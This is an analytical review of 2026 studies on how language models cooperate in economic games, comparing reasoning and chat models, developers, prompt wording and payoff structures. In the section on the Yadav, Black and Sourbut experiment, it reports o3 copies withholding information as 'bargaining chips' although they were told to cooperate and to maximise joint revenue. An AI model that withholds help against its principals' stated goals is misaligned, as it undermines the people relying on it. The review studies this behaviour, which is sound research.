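In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning with no reasoning in seven open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. In one condition, a chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think through the rules and past rounds in up to 500 words and then choose. In the other, the model gave only its choice. This removes reasoning more thoroughly than Affonso's comparison does, because the model had no room to write any. However, OpenAI released its two GPT-OSS models as reasoning models, so they may have reasoned before answering in both conditions.

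Two or three copies of a model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told them that after each round there was a 99 per cent chance of another, and that they should maximise their total in the long run. The games were a prisoner's dilemma with Li and Shirado's payoffs, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, plus 2 points for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation, but a player who claims 4 against a partner's 5 earns 6 points instead of 5.

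The researchers also varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma with no history, where each round is in effect a one-shot game, and the trust game with the longest history.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no history: choice only | With reasoning | Trust game, 80 rounds visible: choice only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.9% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
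| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0% | 47.4% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8% | 42.3% | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 36.0% | 100% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 100% | 54.4% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 81.7% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100% | 37.2% | 100% | 98.3% |

The first two columns give the reasoning explanation its strongest support from any comparison on fixed weights. All seven models cooperated less when they reasoned, by 18 to 97 points. Li and Shirado had found the same with GPT-4o, and here the result holds for models from five companies under instructions that encouraged long-term thinking.

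The gap disappeared when the models could see just one past round of the prisoner's dilemma. All seven then cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time, with or without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemma cooperated 2.7 per cent of the time when the game looked like a single decision and 100 per cent of the time when it looked like an ongoing relationship. It cooperated even in the opening rounds, when there was no history to read, so it must have been responding to being told that it would see the previous round.

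This may explain why GPT-4o, when prompted to reason, mostly kept its points in one-shot games but never free-rode in the 15-round one. Llama 3.3 70B behaved the same way in Liu and colleagues' public goods game. When it reasoned, it contributed 2.9 per cent of the time with no history and in practically every round with any history.

Even when models can see the history of play, reasoning reduces cooperation in some games. The most extreme case, shown in the last two columns of the table, is Llama 3.3 in the trust game, which cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9 per cent of rounds with it. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to what the models write. With 80 rounds in view, models tend to list old defections in their reasoning and use them to justify another. With two rounds visible, Gemma switched to cooperation to break a run of mutual defection. With 80 visible,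 it noted in round 256 that its partner always defected and decided to keep defecting too.

To test this account, the researchers replaced most of the visible history with invented rounds of mutual cooperation while keeping the prompt the same length. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the content of the history mattered, not just its length.

Across all four games, the effect of reasoning was less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. With no history, reasoning lowered cooperation in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and game and raised it in 8, five of them in the trust game. With 80 rounds visible, it lowered cooperation in 17, made no difference in 7 and raised it in 4. In the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, Gemma never contributed when it gave only its choice, but contributed 53 per cent of the time when it reasoned. Many of the other differences are a few percentage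 points in either direction.

Some of the data also look doubtful. Without reasoning, Gemma's rate in the public goods game was zero at every history length except three rounds, where it jumped to 79.2 per cent, close to the 71.0 it reached with reasoning. Mistral's rate without reasoning in the traveller's dilemma jumped to 22.4 per cent at three rounds, almost the same as its 22.3 with reasoning, but was 9.3 and 9.6 at the history lengths on either side. The most likely explanation is that the models did reason in some of the runs recorded as having no reasoning. The results at other history lengths don't show this jump.

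The cooperative option was also labelled A0 in three of the four games. A model that gives only its choice may rely on the label more than one that works through the payoffs. This could partly explain the 100 per cent rates in the prisoner's dilemma, but not Gemma's failure to pick A0 in the public goods game.

Together with the thinking-mode results, these experiments support the claim that reasoning often lowers cooperation when a model takes the game to be a single decision, but not that it makes models selfish in general. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception, since it kept cooperating in one-shot games with thinking on. When a model expects to meet its partner again, reasoning may raise cooperation, lower it sharply or have no effect, depending on the model and the game.

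### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek built its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained base model. Among published comparisons, this pair comes closest to being one model with and without reasoning training. Li and Shirado found R1 less cooperative than V3, but Affonso found R1 more cooperative.

| Measure | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado: prisoner's dilemma, one round | 3% | 0% |
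| Li and Shirado: public goods game, one round | 23% | 0% |
| Affonso: all cooperation games, all rounds | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| Affonso: round 1 (implied) | 42% | 29% |
| Affonso: rounds 2–10 (implied) | 30% | 37% |
| Affonso: after partner cooperated | 54.8% | 50.7% |
| Affonso: after partner defected | 8.8% | 22.8% |

Most of the conflict comes from the length of the games. In the first round of Affonso's games, R1 cooperated less often than V3, as it did in Li and Shirado's one-shot games. The first-round gap was about 13 percentage points, too wide to put down to chance. R1 overtook V3 only in the later rounds.

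R1 cooperated more often than V3, partly because it was more than twice as likely to cooperate with a partner who had just defected. It was slightly less likely than V3 to return a partner's cooperation. If R1's partners had made the same moves as V3's, R1 would have cooperated in about 35 or 36 per cent of the later rounds, compared with 30 per cent for V3. The rest of R1's lead comes from its partners cooperating more, perhaps because R1 had cooperated after they defected.

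It is hard to tell whether this is generosity. R1 might have reasoned that a cooperative move could end a run of mutual defection, as some of the models did in *The Memory Curse*. But R1 cooperated less after cooperation and more after defection, which is also what a model would do if it paid less attention to its partner. Affonso pools ten games, but his full data would show whether R1's forgiveness holds in the prisoner's dilemma alone.

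Other differences between the studies could matter too. Only Affonso shuffled the options. V3 and R1 played different numbers of cooperation games in Affonso's study (328 and 283), so they may have faced somewhat different opponents. DeepSeek has released updated versions of both models, and Affonso accessed them through an intermediary, so the two studies may have tested different versions.

Even a clean result from this pair wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek gave V3 its own training as a chat model. A gap between the two could come from that chat training, from how reasoning training changed R1's weights, or from the reasoning R1 writes before every move.

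### What reasoning training does to the weights

Comparing a model with thinking on and off can't fill this gap, because both runs come after the training. Suppose the training lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation from 60 to 40 per cent. Affonso would then have measured about 40 per cent in both modes, and turning thinking on would have had no apparent effect. His results are good evidence that Haiku's thinking stage does little, but they don't show what happened to Haiku before its release.

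Liu and colleagues did measure a model's play before and after training, though they used a different kind of training. They collected reasoning texts from the public goods game, kept only those focused on long-term benefits, and trained Mistral 7B to produce similar text by adjusting a small set of added weights. They selected the texts for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation.

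With 80 rounds visible, the trained model's contributions in the public goods game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent. Its cooperation rate also rose in the three games it hadn't trained on, from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the traveller's dilemma. Its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming stayed about the same or rose slightly.

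The researchers take the transfer to the other games as a sign that the model learned a way of reasoning and not just a label to pick. The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game are weak evidence for this because, according to the paper, the cooperative option was called A0 in both, as it was in the training game. The traveller's dilemma is better evidence because its cooperative option was A3, but between 12 and 25 per cent of runs of that game at some history lengths still collapsed into defection.

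The experiment shows that training on reasoning can change how a model plays games it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show whether ordinary reasoning training makes models more or less cooperative, because Liu and colleagues trained on texts about the benefits of cooperation. If anything, it suggests that the effect depends on what the reasoning is about. A company that included cooperative problems in its reasoning training might get a cooperative reasoning model.

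None of the four main studies (by Li and Shirado, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Affonso, and Liu and colleagues) put a model through ordinary reasoning training and measured its cooperation before and after. An experimenter could do this with three copies of one open-weight chat model. The first would stay unchanged, and the second would go through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers after long reasoning. The third would train for equally long on the same problems but have to answer directly, to show whether further training of any kind weakens the habits the model learned as a chat model.

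All three copies would then play one-shot and repeated games with shuffled options, once with room to reason and once answering immediately. If the second copy cooperated less than the others even when it answered immediately, reasoning training would have changed its disposition. If it cooperated less only when it reasoned, the cause would be the reasoning it had learned to write. If cooperation fell equally in the second and third copies, the cause would be extra training of any kind.

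The experimenter would need to repeat the training several times, because a single run could drift one way by luck. They would also need to start from at least two companies' models, which would test the developer explanation too. If the same mathematics training made one company's model selfish and left another's as cooperative as before, the effect of reasoning would depend on what each company had taught its model beforehand.

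## Whether low cooperation shows selfishness

A model can defect for reasons other than selfishness, although a low cooperation rate has so far stood for selfishness. It may have worked out the best move under the rules, as a generous person does when playing poker. It may also have read the prompt as an exercise whose expected answer is to defect. Selfishness and these other motives all lead to the same choice in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can only tell them apart by changing the game. Three studies from 2026 did this. One added a game in which cooperating gives the highest payoff, another told models that their partner thinks as they do, and the third let models help without losing anything.

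### Generous and extortionate partners

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, which the experiment presented as people from an online pool. Half of the partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. The other half were extortionate. They often exploited cooperation, but cooperated just enough to tempt the model to keep cooperating.

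The researchers also told each model in advance whether its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and showed it a picture of the partner's face after every round. The chat models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the reasoning models were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The researchers analysed the chat models together with people from an earlier experiment with the same design, so the averages for the chat models include those people.

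| Partner | Chat models and people | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Extortionate | 33.4% (probably a misprint) | 17.7% |
| Cooperative reputation | 58.5% | 61.9% |
| Competitive reputation | 33.4% | 41.5% |

The 33.4 per cent figure for extortionate partners is identical to the one for partners with a competitive reputation, with the same margin of error, and it doesn't fit the other results. The averages by facial expression range from 43.6 to 54.6 per cent, with the neutral face in between, so the overall average must be between about 47 and 51 per cent. If the rate with generous partners was 74.4 per cent, the rate with extortionate partners must have been between 20 and 28 per cent. Even so, the reasoning models distinguished more sharply between generous and extortionate partners.

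The newer models didn't cooperate less overall. Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time and Claude 4.6 56.7 per cent, while OpenAI's rate rose from 42.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 54.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. Li and Shirado, by contrast, found that cooperation collapsed in one-shot games.

The 17.7 per cent cooperation rate looks like retaliation. The researchers compared each model's moves with a set of simple strategies to find the best match. Against extortionate partners, the reasoning models' play most resembled tit for tat, unless the partner had a competitive reputation. Against generous partners, it most resembled cooperating every time, with one exception for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's explanation for one defection was that it would avoid repeatedly getting the lowest payoff, and that it might go back to cooperating if its partner did.

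The cooperation rate of a model that plays like this depends on how many of its partners are extortionate. In this experiment half of them were, and the reasoning models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time. With the same behaviour, they would have cooperated 42 per cent of the time if two-thirds of the partners had been extortionate, and 67 per cent if one-third had been.

High cooperation with a generous partner isn't evidence of kindness either. Mutual cooperation earned 5 points a round and mutual defection 3, so a selfish player who expected retaliation would also cooperate. GPT-5.2 fits that description, since it cooperated with generous partners until the last round and then always defected.

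### A game in which cooperation pays best

The researchers then changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better for the player whatever the partner did. Economists call this a harmony game. The model chose between investing in "project green", the cooperative option, and "project blue" in both games.

| Model's choice | Partner's choice | Points for the model, prisoner's dilemma | Points for the model, harmony game |
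|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 5 | 8 |
| Green | Blue | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | Green | 7 | 7 |
| Blue | Blue | 3 | 3 |

In the harmony game, green earns a player 1 point more than blue if the partner picks green and 4 points more if the partner picks blue. Picking green also earns the partner more. A selfish player and a kind one should therefore both pick green in every round.

The chat models picked it only about 60 per cent of the time. They mostly cooperated with generous partners and often defected against extortionate ones, as they had in the prisoner's dilemma. After a round of mutual defection, GPT-4o reasoned that it was probably safer to defect again. Claude 3.5 chose blue because it would "ensure I receive at least 7 points", but blue would have earned 3 if the partner also chose blue. Yet every model had made no mistakes in quizzes on the rules of the main task. The researchers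 connect this to what other authors call Potemkin understanding, in which a model does well on standard tests of a concept but can't apply it.

This suggests that the chat models that seemed kind earlier were copying their partners without weighing anyone's points. In a prisoner's dilemma, copying can look like kindness towards a generous partner or prudence towards an extortionate one. In the harmony game, copying a defector lowers both players' points, so neither kindness nor selfishness can explain it. The chat models' 74 per cent cooperation with generous partners may therefore be weak evidence of what they value. Chat models may still sometimes share out of something like generosity, since Li and Shirado's gave away 41 to 50 per cent of their points in the dictator game, where they had no partner's move to copy.

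The reasoning models picked green in every round of the harmony game, so their defections in the prisoner's dilemma were not due to confusion or to a habit of defecting in anything that looks like a dilemma. The harmony game can show that a model understands its payoffs and is not spiteful, but it can't distinguish a kind model from a perfectly selfish one, because either would pick green every time if it calculated well.

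To test whether thinking produced the difference, the researchers reran the harmony game with each reasoning model's thinking effort at its minimum. All three still cooperated, except that Claude 4.6 defected in the fifth round of one game to push its partner, which had chosen blue four times in a row, to change. GPT-5.2 always chose green but sometimes explained the choice less accurately. The researchers conclude that thinking at the moment of choice doesn't fully explain the difference, and that the newer models may have gained some of their skill in training.

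The two groups of models differ in more than reasoning, so the researchers recommend testing a single model with thinking off and with thinking on at several levels. They knew that explaining a choice can change it, so they asked the chat models for explanations only in separate runs. But they asked the reasoning models to explain every choice in the main experiment, which is another difference between the groups.

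Their tests of six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also count against reasoning as the full explanation. None of the six fully cooperated in the harmony game, although at least two, from Moonshot and Alibaba, were thinking models.

### Partners who decide alike

The hardest test for cooperation is a one-round prisoner's dilemma with no history and an instruction to earn as many points as possible. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave this test to nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator earned nothing. The eight newer models, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, defected practically every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, chose more or less at random.

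If the developer sets a model's disposition, it didn't show in this study. Claude Haiku 4.5 defected like the rest, and so did Gemini 3 Flash, which had cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated games. But the study didn't include any of the large Claude models, which stood out in Affonso's data. The instructions also matter, because a model that defects after being told to maximise its points is doing what it was told. Li and Shirado gave no such instruction, and GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of their 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

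Kundu and colleagues then told the model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own when facing the same strategic problem, for example 70 per cent. They also told it that both agents were independently trying to maximise their own points and that the other agent had received the same information. They tested similarity scores from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and collected ten answers for each.

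Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. They reached full cooperation at similarity scores between 60 and 80 per cent. The payoffs and the instruction to maximise points stayed the same throughout.

Expected points explain the switch. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability s, the similarity, and otherwise defects. If the model cooperates, it gets 2 points when the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, so it expects 2s. If it defects, the partner defects either way, and the model gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better when similarity is above 50 per cent. Several models wrote out this calculation. Qwen 3.5, told that the similarity was 40 per cent, calculated 0.8 for cooperating and 1.0 for defecting, and defected.

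The similarity above which cooperation is better depends on what the model assumes a partner who doesn't match it will do. In one answer at 80 per cent similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued cooperation at 1.6 points and defection at 1.4. The 1.4 is right only if a partner who doesn't match the model does the opposite. At similarity s, defecting then earns s + 3(1 − s) points, and cooperation is better only when s is above 75 per cent. This may be one reason some models switched to cooperation only at a similarity above 50 per cent.

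If models calculate in this way, raising the reward for mutual cooperation should lower the threshold. When mutual cooperation earned 5 points instead of 2, the same calculation gave a threshold of 20 per cent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50 per cent, and the models' play hardly changed when this was done.

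The calculation assumes that a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Evidential decision theory supports this assumption, but causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice. Because the partner chooses separately, the model's choice can't affect the partner's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting at any level of similarity. GPT-5.4 Mini followed causal decision theory and defected at every similarity score, even 100 per cent. It wrote, "Since both players reason the same way, both will choose A1" (the label for defecting). Philosophers disagree about which theory is right, so the model's defection is as compatible with a view about rational choice as with greed.

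The models' written reasoning also suggests that most of the cooperators were no less self-interested than the defectors. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, checked each text for 17 kinds of justification. Pursuing its own payoff was important to every model at every similarity score, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, the models more often argued that players in the same position would reach the same decision. They cooperated because they expected to earn more, so whether a model cooperated is a poor sign of how kind or selfish it is.

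#### More reasoning and different wording

Kundu and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash, at four levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest, they asked for only the choice, with no written steps. At all four levels, Gemini defected when similarity was low and cooperated when it was high. The change was gradual at low effort, but at high effort it happened abruptly at 50 per cent, exactly the calculated threshold. More reasoning therefore made Gemini more consistent, and whether it raised or lowered cooperation depended on the similarity score. An experimenter who used only scores below 50 per cent could have concluded that reasoning makes models selfish, and could have concluded the opposite using only scores above it.

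Changing the wording had large effects on some models and none on others. The researchers replaced "similar" with "different" or "dissimilar" and reversed the scores, so that 30 per cent different meant the same as 70 per cent similar. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Mini played as before. Gemma now cooperated only when its partner was 0 per cent different. Claude Haiku had been erratic under the original wording, cooperating 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100. Under the new wording it defected at every score. When the prompt attributed the score to a named test, Haiku cooperated at generally high rates from 60 per cent similarity upwards.

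Some models responded to irrelevant information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another condition, the similarity score supposedly came from comparing the two agents' random coin tosses or die rolls, and Gemini and Claude still cooperated based on this score. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as uninformative, but when it reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

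These models may have treated the mention of similarity as a hint that the experimenter wanted cooperation. That would also explain some of the cooperation at high scores, but hints alone do not easily explain the abrupt switch at 50 per cent or the response to higher payoffs.

The models also had more trouble cooperating with two partners than with one. By the same calculation as before, the threshold for contributing in the researchers' three-player public goods game is again 50 per cent similarity. Gemini contributed at high rates from 60 per cent similarity, but DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude stopped contributing altogether. A model may calculate correctly for a pair but make mistakes in a group, in which case a low contribution rate would reflect its skill rather than selfishness.

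### When helping costs nothing

In all of these games except the harmony game, one can defend keeping the points as the rational move in a single round. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment where this defense doesn't apply. Ten copies of one model worked in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A copy could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked, without penalty.

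A copy that sent a piece also kept it, so helping another copy did not change its own earnings. A public directory listed who held what. The prompt told every copy to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. The best policy was to ask for everything missing, send whatever others asked for and submit immediately. A simple program following this policy completed 204 tasks on average, and the researchers reported each model's result as a percentage of that average.

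A model could score low because it wouldn't share information or because it was bad at the task. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the necessary requests, and the copies only had to answer them and submit their tasks, so a low score points to unwillingness to share. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, and the copies only had to ask and submit, so a low score points to incompetence. The researchers also searched the copies' private notes for talk of withholding information or using it to bargain.

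| Model | Developer | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Notes with talk of withholding or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenAI | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
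| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | OpenAI | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly in normal play, but for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it only had to answer requests and badly when it had to make them, so it cooperated but was not very competent. o3 reached 95 per cent when the system answered for it and 15 per cent when it had to answer others, so it could do the job but didn't share.

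The evidence that o3-mini is selfish is weaker. In normal play its copies answered 95 per cent of one another's requests and reached half of the maximum score, which a model that refuses to help couldn't do. Their score fell to 17 per cent of the maximum only when the system wrote the requests, and their notes barely mention withholding. The copies may have handled the large number of automatic messages badly, in which case the low score doesn't measure unwillingness. Automating the requests also removes most of the paradox in the paper's title. In normal play the less capable o3-mini did three times as well as o3, but with requests automated the two were about equal. Across all eight models, the researchers found no significant correlation between general capability and performance, which is unsurprising with so few models.

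For o3, the best evidence is its notes. In one, a copy called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". In another, a copy planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". That plan makes little sense in a game where senders keep what they send, so o3 may have misunderstood the rules. The researchers, however, believe that it withheld information deliberately. Their search counted any use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones, so the 39.3 per cent figure may be a little high. But the same search found nothing in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

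o3 earned nothing by withholding, so this was not selfishness in the economist's sense. Ten copies of o3 together completed about 34 of a possible 200 tasks. The withholding looks more like a habit of treating every exchange as a negotiation. Li and Shirado similarly suggest that reasoning models learn to see problems as contests. This experiment supports their suggestion better than their own games do, because its payoffs gave no reason to compete.

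Yadav and colleagues tested three remedies, which give further clues about motive. They paid copies a bonus of 1,000 dollars, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece they shared. They also spelled out the best policy in three steps, and hid the copies' notes, public messages and a board that displayed everyone's revenue. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks, while the explicit policy raised it by 83 per cent. GPT-5 Mini's output rose more with the policy (99 per cent) than with the bonus (75 per cent).

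A selfish model would respond to the bonus and ignore an instruction that left its earnings unchanged. GPT-5 Mini doubled its output when told to send information to agents who asked for it, so part of its earlier failure must have come from how it interpreted the general instruction to cooperate. o3 fits the selfish pattern better, though not perfectly. However, a bonus also hints that the experimenter wants the model to share. Hiding the revenue board and the other information raised GPT-5 Mini's output by about half, which suggests that seeing a ranking encouraged it to compete. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15 per cent worse without that information, but its results varied too much between runs for the drop to mean much.

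Neither reasoning alone nor the developer alone explains the results. The three models that scored below 20 per cent when requests were automated are all OpenAI reasoning models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers and shared almost perfectly. DeepSeek-R1, which never contributed to the pot in Li and Shirado's public goods game, answered 96 per cent of the automated requests, so its free-riding in that game evidently didn't reflect a general refusal to help others.

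OpenAI's other chat models might also have shared, but the study includes only GPT-4.1 Mini, which answered 87 per cent of the automated requests and failed mainly at submitting its tasks. All the free-riders among the reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested also came from OpenAI, so the cause may be something in how OpenAI trained its reasoning models in 2024 and 2025.

### One model at 96 per cent and at 8 per cent

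A model's cooperation rate can depend heavily on the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google chat model, was tested in three studies that differed in many ways. In Li and Shirado's study, it cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which would make it one of the most cooperative models they tested. In Affonso's, it cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time, the third-lowest rate among his 25 models. In the study with scripted partners, its rate was between GPT-4o's 42.9 per cent and Claude 3.5's 56.8 per cent.

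| | Li and Shirado | Study with scripted partners | Affonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 96% | between 43% and 57% | 8.3% |
| The choice as the prompt describes it | Give points to a partner or keep them | Invest in project green or project blue | Choose one of two letters |
| Position of the cooperative option | Always Option A | Green, which the rules name first | Shuffled |
| Length | One round, with future interaction "uncertain" | 20 rounds | Usually ten rounds |
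| Partner | Moves not shown | Scripted, with a reputation and a face | Fixed strategies and other cheap models |
| Games behind the rate | One | One | Ten |

A habit of picking the first option can't be the whole explanation. It could have produced the 96 per cent, since the model picked Option A in nearly every game with lettered options. Affonso shuffled the options, so a model that always picked the first one would have cooperated about half the time. Gemini cooperated much less often than that, so in his games it was choosing to defect. The habit also can't explain why Gemini gave away 47 per cent of its points in Li and Shirado's dictator game, which had no options to order.

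The known length of the game is a better candidate explanation for the low cooperation, because it allows backward induction, but the games with scripted partners had a known length too. In their last round, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated with generous partners in 257 of 351 cases, or 73 per cent. In Affonso's games, its average cooperation rate did not exceed 18.5 per cent in any round, including the first.

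Differences in payoffs are an unlikely cause. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points in Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma and 7, 5, 3 and 2 in the game with scripted partners. In both, defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The cooperation rate he reports also covers nine other games, some of them harsher, so this comparison rules out payoffs only for the standard version.

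Gemini's partners explain less of its low cooperation in Affonso's games than one might expect. Many of the cheap models it met defected often, which would lower the cooperation rate of any model that retaliates. But Gemini hardly responded to its partners' moves, cooperating only 12.5 per cent of the time after a partner had just cooperated and 6.1 per cent of the time after a defection.

That leaves the wording and the social cues. Li and Shirado's prompt describes giving points to someone, and the obvious reply for a model trained to be helpful is to give them. Affonso's describes payoffs attached to two letters, which looks more like a problem to solve. The games with scripted partners gave the partner a reputation and a face, and Gemini responded to the face more than the other chat models did. In the last round against a generous partner, Gemini cooperated in 104 of 117 games (89 per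 cent) when the partner's face had shown cooperative emotions and in 59 of 117 (50 per cent) when it had shown competitive ones. The partner's strategy was the same in both cases.

The three teams may not have tested exactly the same model either. The scripted-partner study used an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Affonso accessed his version through the intermediary OpenRouter. No one has tested which of the differences matters most. Affonso registered a plan to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the personality in the prompt, but he didn't run those conditions at scale.

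An experimenter could easily test this by starting with Li and Shirado's prompt and changing one feature at a time, first shuffling the options, then replacing "give" and "keep" with letters, then announcing ten rounds. If the cooperation rate fell mainly when the words changed, the 96 per cent would reflect how Gemini 2.0 Flash responds to a request to give. If it fell mainly when the number of rounds was announced, the model would have been calculating its payoffs all along.

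## What play in games shows about a developer's character

Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one study and 8 per cent in another, so it is hard to judge that model's character, let alone Google's. People still draw conclusions about companies from such games. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports on the tournament in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros of the University of Oxford ran.

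The paper is a little more careful than the headline. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that OpenAI's models "remained highly cooperative, a trait that proved catastrophic in hostile environments". But they also treat "OpenAI" and "Gemini" as players with lasting characters. They asked a Gemini model to sum up each player, and it compared Gemini to Henry Kissinger, OpenAI to Woodrow Wilson and Anthropic to George H. W. Bush.

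### The models behind the company names

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator none. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, and mutual defection earned each 1. Six of the tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, and two copies each of one OpenAI model and one Google model. Everyone played everyone else in each of five phases. Strategies that scored above average tended to gain copies in the next phase, and low scorers lost copies.

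Each match had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. The prompt included this probability and instructions for the models to maximise their total score and write out their reasoning before each move. The last tournament added a model from Anthropic.

| Developer | Model | Released | Reasoning stage before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | No |
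| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | Yes, by default |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | No |

The companies haven't published the sizes of these models, but all five were cheap and fast. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* notes that they were relatively small and in some cases old. When the paper first appeared in July 2025, OpenAI was also selling its reasoning model o3 and Anthropic was selling the much larger Claude Opus 4, but the study included neither. The 404 Media article doesn't name the versions tested.

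The newer OpenAI and Google models also differed in whether they reasoned. According to Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, Gemini 2.5 models think by default, and developers can turn this off by setting the "thinking budget" to zero. Payne and Alloui-Cros report leaving Gemini's settings at their defaults, so Gemini 2.5 Flash probably reasoned before it wrote the explanation that the prompt requested, while GPT-4o mini only wrote the explanation.

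The table gives the cooperation rates in the five tournaments that varied only the models and the chance of ending.

| Chance of ending after each round | OpenAI's model | Google's model | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 80.9% | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 63.1% | 18 |
| 25% | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 80.2% | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 47.3% | 33 |
| 10% | GPT-4o mini: 87.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 85.2% | 2 |
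| 25% | GPT-4o mini: 87.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 76.8% | 10 |
| 75% | GPT-4o mini: 95.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.2% | 94 |

The two older models are the fairer comparison because neither had a reasoning stage. OpenAI's model cooperated more, which is some evidence of a difference between the companies, although the models are 14 months apart. The newer models played almost alike when matches tended to be long. The word "catastrophic" comes from a tournament in which matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran it once, and GPT-4o mini made fewer than 200 decisions in it before it was eliminated.

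Matches in that tournament lasted 1.33 rounds on average, so it was close to a one-shot game. In Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, chat models from OpenAI and Google nearly always cooperated, while the two companies' reasoning models rarely did. The tournament results fit that pattern, since GPT-4o mini, a chat model, cooperated 95.7 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, 2.2 per cent. The reported difference between Google and OpenAI may therefore be a difference between reasoning and chat models. Running the tournament again with Gemini's thinking budget at zero and an OpenAI reasoning model in place of GPT-4o mini would test this.

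### What "catastrophic" meant

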